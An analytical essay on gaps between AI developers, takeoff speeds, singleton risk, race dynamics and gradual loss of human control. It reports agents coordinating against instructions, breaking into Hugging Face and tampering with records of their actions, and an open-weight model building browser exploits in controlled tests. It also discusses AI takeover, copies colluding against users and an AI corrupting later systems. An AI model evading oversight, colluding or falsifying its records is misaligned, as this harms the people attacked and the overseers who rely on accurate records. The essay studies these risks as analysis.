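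In cybersecurity, the delay was six to seven months in October. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

A model half a year behind the leader can still be dangerous. In Epoch's controlled tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but that hadn't yet reached users. Open-weight models can spread capabilities like this to many people, although a leader would have had months to prepare for them.

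Every model to set a record on Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could grow to about nine months if restrictions on copying slow Chinese developers further. The US Department of Commerce has tightened rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to chips, while DeepSeek is moving to chips made by Huawei. That move may slow DeepSeek now but make later American restrictions less effective.

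### Leads that the public can't see

Public scores cover only the models that outsiders can test, so they misstate the gap between two developers when one keeps its models private longer than the other. If the public gap is four months, the real gap is six months when the leader held its model back for two months and the follower released its own immediately. The real gap is two months if only the follower waited two months, and four if both did.

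Epoch AI thinks its figures probably understate the lead of closed models over open ones, because leading companies don't always release their most capable models. It also cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers have worked harder to raise scores on public ones.

Outsiders can't tell whether estimates of the gap between the leading closed developers are too large or too small. METR's study included Anthropic's unreleased models, but no outside group has published a comparable study of unreleased models at OpenAI or Google.

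METR's results also don't show that Anthropic is pulling away. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found a 1.4-fold speed-up across all developers' models and a 1.9-fold speed-up for Anthropic's alone. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Both figures measure a change from an earlier pace, so a company that speeds up from a slow start may only be catching up.

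### From a fast rise to dominance

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom bases his argument on a comparison between the time AI takes to go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman and the time separating the leading projects.

1. If the rise takes days or weeks and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader finishes before the rival begins.
2. The leader then has AI far better than anyone else's at research, strategy, persuasion and hacking.
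3. It can use that AI to gain resources and technology and to hold back its rivals.
4. This may give it a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to create a singleton.

If the rise takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at once. If it takes months or a few years, Bostrom thought there might be only one project going through it or several.

On this argument, recent gaps between developers make a single leader less likely unless the rise is very fast. If the rise takes a year and the second developer starts seven weeks after the first, both would be rising at the same time for about ten months. If the gap is seven months, as between the United States and China, they would overlap for only five months. A developer could therefore have close rivals at home while its country is well ahead of all others.

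Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in a 2019 essay that a slower rise can also give one project a decisive strategic advantage. The advantage depends on how much better the leader's technology is, and the leader doesn't have to finish before anyone else starts. During a rise lasting several years, technology could advance much faster than it does today. If it advanced ten times as fast, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of progress at today's rate. An army with weapons 20 years more advanced than its opponent's might win easily.

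This argument works only if the lead is long or progress is extremely fast. At ten times the ordinary pace, a four-month lead equals a little over three years of ordinary progress, which would rarely decide a war between large states. At a hundred times the pace, it equals 33 years. A slower rise also gives rivals more time to hire staff, steal secrets and ask their governments for help, so the leader would have many more chances to lose its advantage.

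### Factories and armed forces

Neither argument establishes that better AI would give its developer power over other people. A company can own the best algorithms in the world and still have no factories, soldiers or legal authority. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulatory compliance all take time.

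A short lead matters little in a slow process. Suppose a leader's AI designs a better weapon, and building the factory takes 18 months. A rival three months behind can start its own factory long before the leader's opens. If production then grows two and a half times a year, as new AI computing capacity does now, the leader's output will be only 1.26 times the rival's. If algorithms were improving ten times as fast as today, the same three-month lead would give a 16-fold advantage in algorithms.

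The leader's practical advantage would also be less than 16-fold, since an army whose planning software is 16 times as efficient isn't 16 times as strong. To turn a software lead into dominance, the leader needs something that works within weeks and can stop the follower from building anything.

Hacking is the most obvious possibility. Chan and colleagues suggest that a state could use cyberattacks to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, because AI can act in cyberspace without new factories. If the state could disable an opponent's communications and weapons at once, the opponent's larger army might not matter. But defenders can also use AI to find and repair faults quickly, and some military systems have no connection to the internet. Against a country with nuclear weapons, the attacker would need to be confident that it had disabled almost all of them, because a few surviving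 weapons could destroy the attacker's cities.

A leader might also take control from within. Chan and colleagues warn that people with privileged or secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade key officials. In the longer term, if AI does the work of soldiers and civil servants, anyone seizing power will need fewer people to cooperate. A government is better placed than a company to seize power this way because it already has the army and government offices.

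The leader must also control its own AI, and it might fail to. In the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, although they were supposed to work separately. They broke into Hugging Face's systems and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. If far more capable AI behaved like this, its developer's lead might give power to the AI instead of the developer.

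### Rivals that act early

Other states could act before the leader becomes too strong to stop. Chan and colleagues point out that the prospect of a decisive military lead could give rivals a reason to threaten or take pre-emptive action. Data centres are large, fixed targets that depend on outside power and supplies. A rival could try to sabotage them, cut off materials or threaten war unless the work stopped.

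A rival would have to notice the danger to act in time. Secrecy therefore makes early intervention harder, but it could also provoke an unnecessary intervention if a rival imagines a lead that doesn't exist. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use that monopoly to prevent the Soviet Union from developing its own. Spies inside the American programme helped the Soviet Union build a bomb sooner. A four-year lead was therefore not enough to produce a singleton, though the United States had few bombs for much of that time.

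A leading company's own government could intervene more easily than a foreign one. It could inspect the company, take over its data centres or forbid it to run a model. To escape this, the company would have to become very powerful without its government noticing, so it seems more likely to end up working with its government than overpowering it.

Who can intervene also depends on the kind of explosion. Forethought expects a software-only explosion to give the most power to whoever already has the chips and the best algorithms, probably in the United States. If the explosion were large enough, one company could pull very far ahead. If progress also needed better chips, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain influence because they control parts of the supply chain. If it needed many more factories and power stations, China and the Gulf states could also play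 a large part, because they can expand their industries quickly. Frictions that slow the leader therefore also spread power, because the leader has to depend on more people who can refuse to help.

### Pauses and control of chips

A leader that pauses alone gives up some or all of its lead. Suppose algorithms are improving ten times as fast as they do now and the leader is three months ahead, which makes its algorithms 16 times as efficient as the follower's. An 11-day pause, as long as OpenAI's in September 2026, would reduce that advantage to about 11 times. At the current pace, a three-month lead makes the leader's algorithms 1.32 times as efficient, and the same pause would reduce that to 1.27 times. In either case, a three-month pause would let the follower catch up.

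A lead therefore also gives a developer time to spend on safety without falling behind. But the developer has to know how long the lead is. If it thinks it is three months ahead, but a rival's unreleased model is only one month behind, a two-month pause would put the rival in front. A developer wary of this might decide not to pause at all.

A joint pause avoids this problem, because the gap in capability stays the same if everyone stops and restarts on the same days. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Each company would still need a way to check that the others weren't continuing in secret, and Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare tools for this before an agreement is needed.

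Governments can change the size of the lead more directly by controlling chips. Epoch AI's newsletter estimates that about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. Competing companies divide the American share, and if four of them held equal parts, each would have 18 per cent of the world's total. With equally good algorithms and λ = 0.5, one of them would progress about 1.3 times as fast as a Chinese project that used all of China's chips. If the American government combined the four, the joint project would progress about 2.7 times as fast, and China would fall another seven and a half months behind each year instead of three.

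This calculation assumes that all the chips go to research, so it overstates what either country could do while still serving customers. It also assumes that China learns nothing from American work. But it shows how a government could create a dominant leader when competition between the companies would not have. Combining the companies would also remove the domestic rivals that are now only weeks or months apart.

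Chip controls can also keep developers closer together, for instance if a government limits how many chips the leader may use for automated research. The effect depends largely on who sets the limit. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow research everywhere except at a company it favours.

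## One system or many

"Single" can mean one AI system, one developer or one ruling power, and one of these can exist without the others. A company can run thousands of copies of one model, several companies can answer to one state, and a treaty can create a single world authority without any dominant AI.

| Example | AI systems | Developers | Ruling powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country rents the same model from one company but keeps its own army | One | One | Many |
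| One company overpowers every government using separately trained models for research, hacking and negotiation | Many | One | One |
| Competing developers all obey the same dominant state | Many | Many | One |
| A treaty organisation enforces limits on AI everywhere | Many | Many | One |

Of the table's columns, only the last determines whether the result is a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, also requires a singleton to control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine that hardly anyone notices, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. The company in the first row doesn't qualify, but it would come close if every army depended on its model and the company could switch the model off.

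In late 2026 the world has many AI systems, several leading developers and several powerful states, but the number of AI copies is growing fastest. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* expects the effective workforce of each leading American developer to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI. That growth would not increase the number of independent powers.

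### When copies act as one

Copies of a model have the same weights but receive different instructions and information. They count as one agent to the extent that they pursue a common goal even when their instructions conflict. For example, if one copy negotiates for a buyer and another for a seller, they are two agents if each gets the best price it can for its client, but they are acting as one if they secretly settle on a price that serves a goal they share.

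A developer could test whether copies would betray their users for one another by giving them conflicting tasks and a way to communicate, then checking whether any sacrifice their own task to help another. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that agents can coordinate when they are supposed to work separately. But they weren't working for opposing clients, so the attack doesn't show that copies would betray their users.

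Copies can also fail together without sharing a goal. Salvaggio points out that today's agents are many instances produced by the same training, and argues that recursive improvement needs more diversity. A hundred thousand copies may keep returning to the same few ideas and overlook the same mistakes. Ord raises the more serious possibility that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every later system. This would be easier at a company where copies of one model write the training code, run the experiments and check the results.

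### The debate of 2008

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how many systems would take part in an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky expected one AI to improve itself from obscurity to overwhelming power, perhaps within weeks. Hanson also expected rapid growth, but spread across many firms that traded improvements with one another.

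Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which develops tools that help improve one another and keeps the best versions to itself until it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed a similar cycle of improvement in 1962, though he never claimed it would let him take over the world. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

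Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, whereas an AI that rewrites its own program feeds each improvement straight into the next. He also expected the improvements to stay with the AI that made them, because different AI systems would represent knowledge in incompatible ways. Even two copies of one program that learned about apples separately would have thoughts "effectively written in a different language". Hanson replied that new technologies usually start with many different designs and then converge on a standard, which makes sharing easier.

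Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of technological landscape:

- Smooth: nobody can dominate, even if competitors keep their discoveries secret.
- Steep: a secretive competitor can pull ahead as its gains compound, but sharing prevents this.
- Cliffs: one discovery can let its owner take over, even if everyone has shared everything up to that point.

He believed AI has cliffs. If he was right, an agreement to share research wouldn't be enough to prevent a singleton. Developers would also need a way to stop whoever made the decisive discovery from using it. He mentioned binding agreements backed by continuous monitoring or inspection of an AI's source code.

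### How their predictions have fared

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews the debate's testable predictions after about fifteen years and concludes that Hanson did slightly better. He was clearly right that AI systems would be able to share improvements. Developers converged on neural networks and largely on the transformer, so an improvement made for text can also help with images or speech. Researchers can also combine two versions of an image generator by averaging their weights.

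Yudkowsky also underestimated how much hardware AI would need. He guessed that a 1996 desktop computer might be able to run a mind about as intelligent as a person's. Progress between 2012 and 2020 depended heavily on training compute, which doubled every six months. This makes it less likely that an obscure project will take over, because a project that needs huge data centres is hard to hide.

Hanson made mistakes of his own. He thought Cyc, a database of facts entered by hand, was a promising route to AI, but today's leading models don't rely on it. He also thought computer simulations of human brains were slightly more likely than programmed AI to come first. Such simulations still seem as distant as they did in 2008.

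Hanson's prediction about sharing has held up less well since that review. The technical barriers to sharing that Yudkowsky expected turned out to be low, but companies now keep their best methods and some of their best models to themselves. Like UberTool, Anthropic in 2026 uses its own tools to build better ones and hides what speeds up its research, but it also sells its models and depends on other companies for chips, which UberTool does not.

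Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about generality. He took Hanson to expect many different AI systems, each good at its own speciality, but he doubted that an AI could replace people in a field such as biology research without also being able to learn many other jobs. He compared such a narrow AI to an economy that could make toasters but no other appliances. The leading models are general, and a single model can write code, translate and help with research. But their abilities are uneven, and developers still buy training tasks for particular jobs.

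Two of Yudkowsky's predictions remain open. Under his theory, if programmers pushed an AI past the level of a very intelligent person, it could not then improve steadily without an intelligence explosion. Progress so far has been smoother than in his main scenario, and people have driven most of it. But today's models surpass experts at some tasks yet make poor decisions about failed research, so it is debatable whether they have reached that level.

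He also predicted, as quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, that once an AI was improving itself, the process should "either peter out rapidly" or explode. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, which doesn't look like either outcome. But people still took part in that research, and the company kept adding chips. The prediction can be properly tested only if AI takes over the rest of the work.

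### Christiano's gradual rise

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that AI would transform the world before anyone built the most powerful systems. A slightly worse version of an invention is usually easier to build, and he expected slightly worse AI to have almost as large an effect. A developer that made a breakthrough would then face rivals that already had powerful AI, and would find it harder to take everyone by surprise.

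Christiano nevertheless considered an intelligence explosion very likely, according to a passage quoted in *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*. Hanson, quoted on the same page, also accepted that an economy based on AI would grow faster than today's. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how fast one AI system would grow compared with the rest. AI growth could therefore be fast without one system pulling ahead, if many systems grow at similar rates.

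According to the research group AI Impacts, Christiano made his prediction testable by specifying that world output should double over a full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow" rise would require growth of about 19 per cent a year for four years, compared with roughly 3 per cent recently.

Neither doubling has happened, so his prediction can't yet be judged. But if AI caused world output to double in a single year before the end of the decade, there would hardly have been time for a four-year doubling first, and he would probably be wrong. His reasoning has held up better within AI research, where useful assistants arrived well before any system that could do the research alone. It looks weaker for the wider economy, because models can now match or beat experts on many tests but haven't caused growth anywhere near 19 per cent a year. If other industries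 remain slow to adopt AI, a much more powerful system could arrive while economic growth is still ordinary.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected AI to automate the many tasks involved in AI research, so that improvement would happen across a whole system of services rather than in a single self-improving mind. One service might generate training data, another test a design, and others develop new services. Such a system could produce agents but wouldn't need a powerful one to run it. By the time anyone could easily build an AI that rewrote itself, he expected, the other services would already offer superintelligent abilities.

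This is a fairly good description of how companies build AI in 2026, since people and many AI agents share the work and no leading model improves by rewriting itself.

Drexler was less accurate about what people would want. He saw no compelling value in general-purpose agents, but developers now use and sell them on a large scale. Most of these agents still work on limited tasks that people give them, so they are closer to the services he described than to an independent ruler. He also argued that developers could easily prevent collusion between superintelligent question-answering systems. The Hugging Face attack involved agents with tools, so it doesn't refute that claim.

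His account leaves the number of developers open. A thousand companies could each supply one service, or one company could own them all. That company could be as powerful as if it owned a single superintelligent agent.

### Whether several powers would remain

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. He pointed to the historical trend from small bands to states and international organisations, and to technologies such as better surveillance and reliable lie detection. Once formed, a singleton might use the same technologies to prevent any challenge and so last indefinitely.

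A permanent singleton would have an advantage over any arrangement between rivals, because it has to form only once, while the rivals have to avoid a takeover every year. If the chance of one forming is 2 per cent a year, the cumulative chance passes 50 per cent after 34 years, or in less than three and a half years if AI makes events move ten times as fast. But if the yearly chance starts at 2 per cent and halves every year, the total over all time is only about 4 per cent. Several powers can therefore coexist permanently only if their relations become steadily safer.

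Rival powers could become a single power through conquest or economic growth. If one power starts with 60 per cent of the world's AI resources and grows by 60 per cent a year while its rival grows by 50 per cent, the rival's share falls from 40 to 26 per cent in ten years. Large organisations usually lose some of this advantage because employees pursue their own interests and managers struggle to supervise them. In his 2014 book, Bostrom suggested that an organisation of AI copies with the same goals could avoid much of this problem and grow far larger.

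Rivals could also merge peacefully. Bostrom considered a treaty between powers a possible route to a singleton, and AI might make a treaty easier to monitor. Two AI systems might agree to build a joint successor with goals both could accept. People might find such an agreement as hard to resist as a conquest.

Other forces keep powers separate. Nuclear weapons let a weaker state deter a stronger one from conquering it. Weaker powers can also combine against the strongest. If the leader has 45 per cent of the resources and its two rivals have 30 and 25 per cent, the rivals together have more. The leader could still break up the alliance by offering one of them a better deal. Bostrom noted that cryptography might make central control harder.

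Specialisation also helps. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that when firms need one another's products, a winner's gains also benefit its suppliers. A chip designer, for example, would ruin itself by putting its only manufacturer out of business. This protection would weaken if AI and robots let one power make everything it needed.

States seem more likely than companies to remain independent, because a government can take over its country's companies or merge them. Today's many AI developers could therefore become two or three national projects, and stay that way for a long time.

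### The dangers of a single power

When a state goes badly wrong, other states can limit the damage. Its people can emigrate, its neighbours can intervene, and more successful countries can show what to change or overtake it. Bostrom points out that a singleton would have nothing outside it to do this. A good singleton might deliberately preserve different societies within itself, but that would be its own decision. If one group controlled it, that group's prejudices could shape the world indefinitely.

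Whether one AI system is more dangerous than several depends on how their failures spread. Suppose each independently developed system has a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous hidden fault. With five systems, the chance that at least one is faulty rises to 41 per cent, but the chance that all five are is only one in 100,000. Five systems are therefore much safer than one if the sound ones can contain a faulty one, but much more dangerous if a single faulty one can cause a catastrophe. Similar training would weaken the protection that having several systems offers, as it would with AI evaluators.

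Trying to create a singleton is also dangerous. Hanson warned that if people believed someone could build an AI to take over the world, most of them would regard the plan as an act of war, even if the AI was meant to have kind values.

Yudkowsky saw more to fear in a world without any common authority. He argued that powers able to attack one another would waste enormous resources on defence, and that nobody could stop the owner of a private, well-defended computer from torturing conscious minds inside it. As an alternative to rule by one AI, he suggested a constitution controlled by majority vote. Bostrom adds that a singleton could prevent arms races and a destructive rush to claim resources in space.

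### Racing to be first

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a simple model of a race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a certain ability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Its score is its ability minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe.

A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. When e = 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

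Suppose everyone knows that the leader's ability exceeds the follower's by Δ, and the leader takes care s. The follower can win only by taking slightly less care than s − Δ, so winning is worth almost s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore holds back only if

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can take more care if it is further ahead or if the teams dislike each other less. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, its care level can be only 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance falls to 60 per cent.

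The table applies the model to teams whose abilities are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. "Unknown" means that teams don't know even their own ability.

| Teams | e = 1, abilities unknown | e = 1, abilities known | e = 0.5, abilities unknown | e = 0.5, abilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |

More teams and greater enmity between them make disaster more likely. Disaster is also more likely when teams know everyone's ability, because those that find they are closely matched take less care. This is a reason to be cautious about publishing detailed comparisons of developers' unreleased models, but not to reject all openness, since information about safety could help rivals check that everyone is keeping an agreement.

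The model assumes that the first team wins everything and that any safety work slows a team down, so its percentages aren't forecasts. But some safety work also makes AI more useful. And if no developer can win everything, coming second is less disastrous, so there is less pressure to cut corners.

Beliefs can create that pressure even if the prize is imaginary. Hanson argued that any technology can turn into a total war if enough people expect their rivals to treat it as one. Yudkowsky thought this could happen only in a steep landscape, and that cliffs made the danger real whatever people believed. Hanson suggested that developers could own large shares in one another, so that each would lose less if another won. In the model, this lowers e. If there are two teams and neither knows its abilities, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 removes the danger.

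### Losing control without a culprit

Avoiding a race and a war might still not keep people in charge. In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how competing companies could gradually push people aside, even though no single AI seized power:

1. Companies let AI take over management because it is faster and cheaper than human managers.
2. Companies that keep human managers lose business, so most of them follow.
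3. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, at a speed and complexity that people can't follow.
4. People find it hard to tell whether all this activity still benefits them. If one company stops, others take its place.
5. Industry eventually uses up or destroys things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

Critch calls this kind of process robust because it doesn't depend on any particular company or AI. If 100 companies each cause 1 per cent of the damage, a company that withdraws prevents at most 1 per cent of it, and less if its competitors expand. Inspectors who checked each AI for hostile intentions might find none.

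But the companies' owners need water and oxygen too. If their AI systems do what they want, those systems could warn them of the danger and help them agree on limits, much as governments have agreed to limit some kinds of pollution. Critch's outcome therefore requires either AI that doesn't serve its owners or owners who can't cooperate in time. The second is quite possible if the automated economy changes faster than governments can negotiate.

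Hanson was more hopeful that people could live alongside far more capable minds. He argued that simulated human minds wouldn't exterminate biological people, because doing so would threaten the property rights and other institutions that kept the peace among the simulated minds. But those institutions might protect people less as people's share of the economy shrank. Suppose people start with half the world's wealth and it grows by 5 per cent a year, while automated companies that no longer answer to their shareholders own the other half and double it every year. After ten years, people are 63 per cent richer but own less than 0.2 per cent of the total. Their safety would then depend on whether the companies could change the rules for people without weakening the rules that protected the companies from one another.
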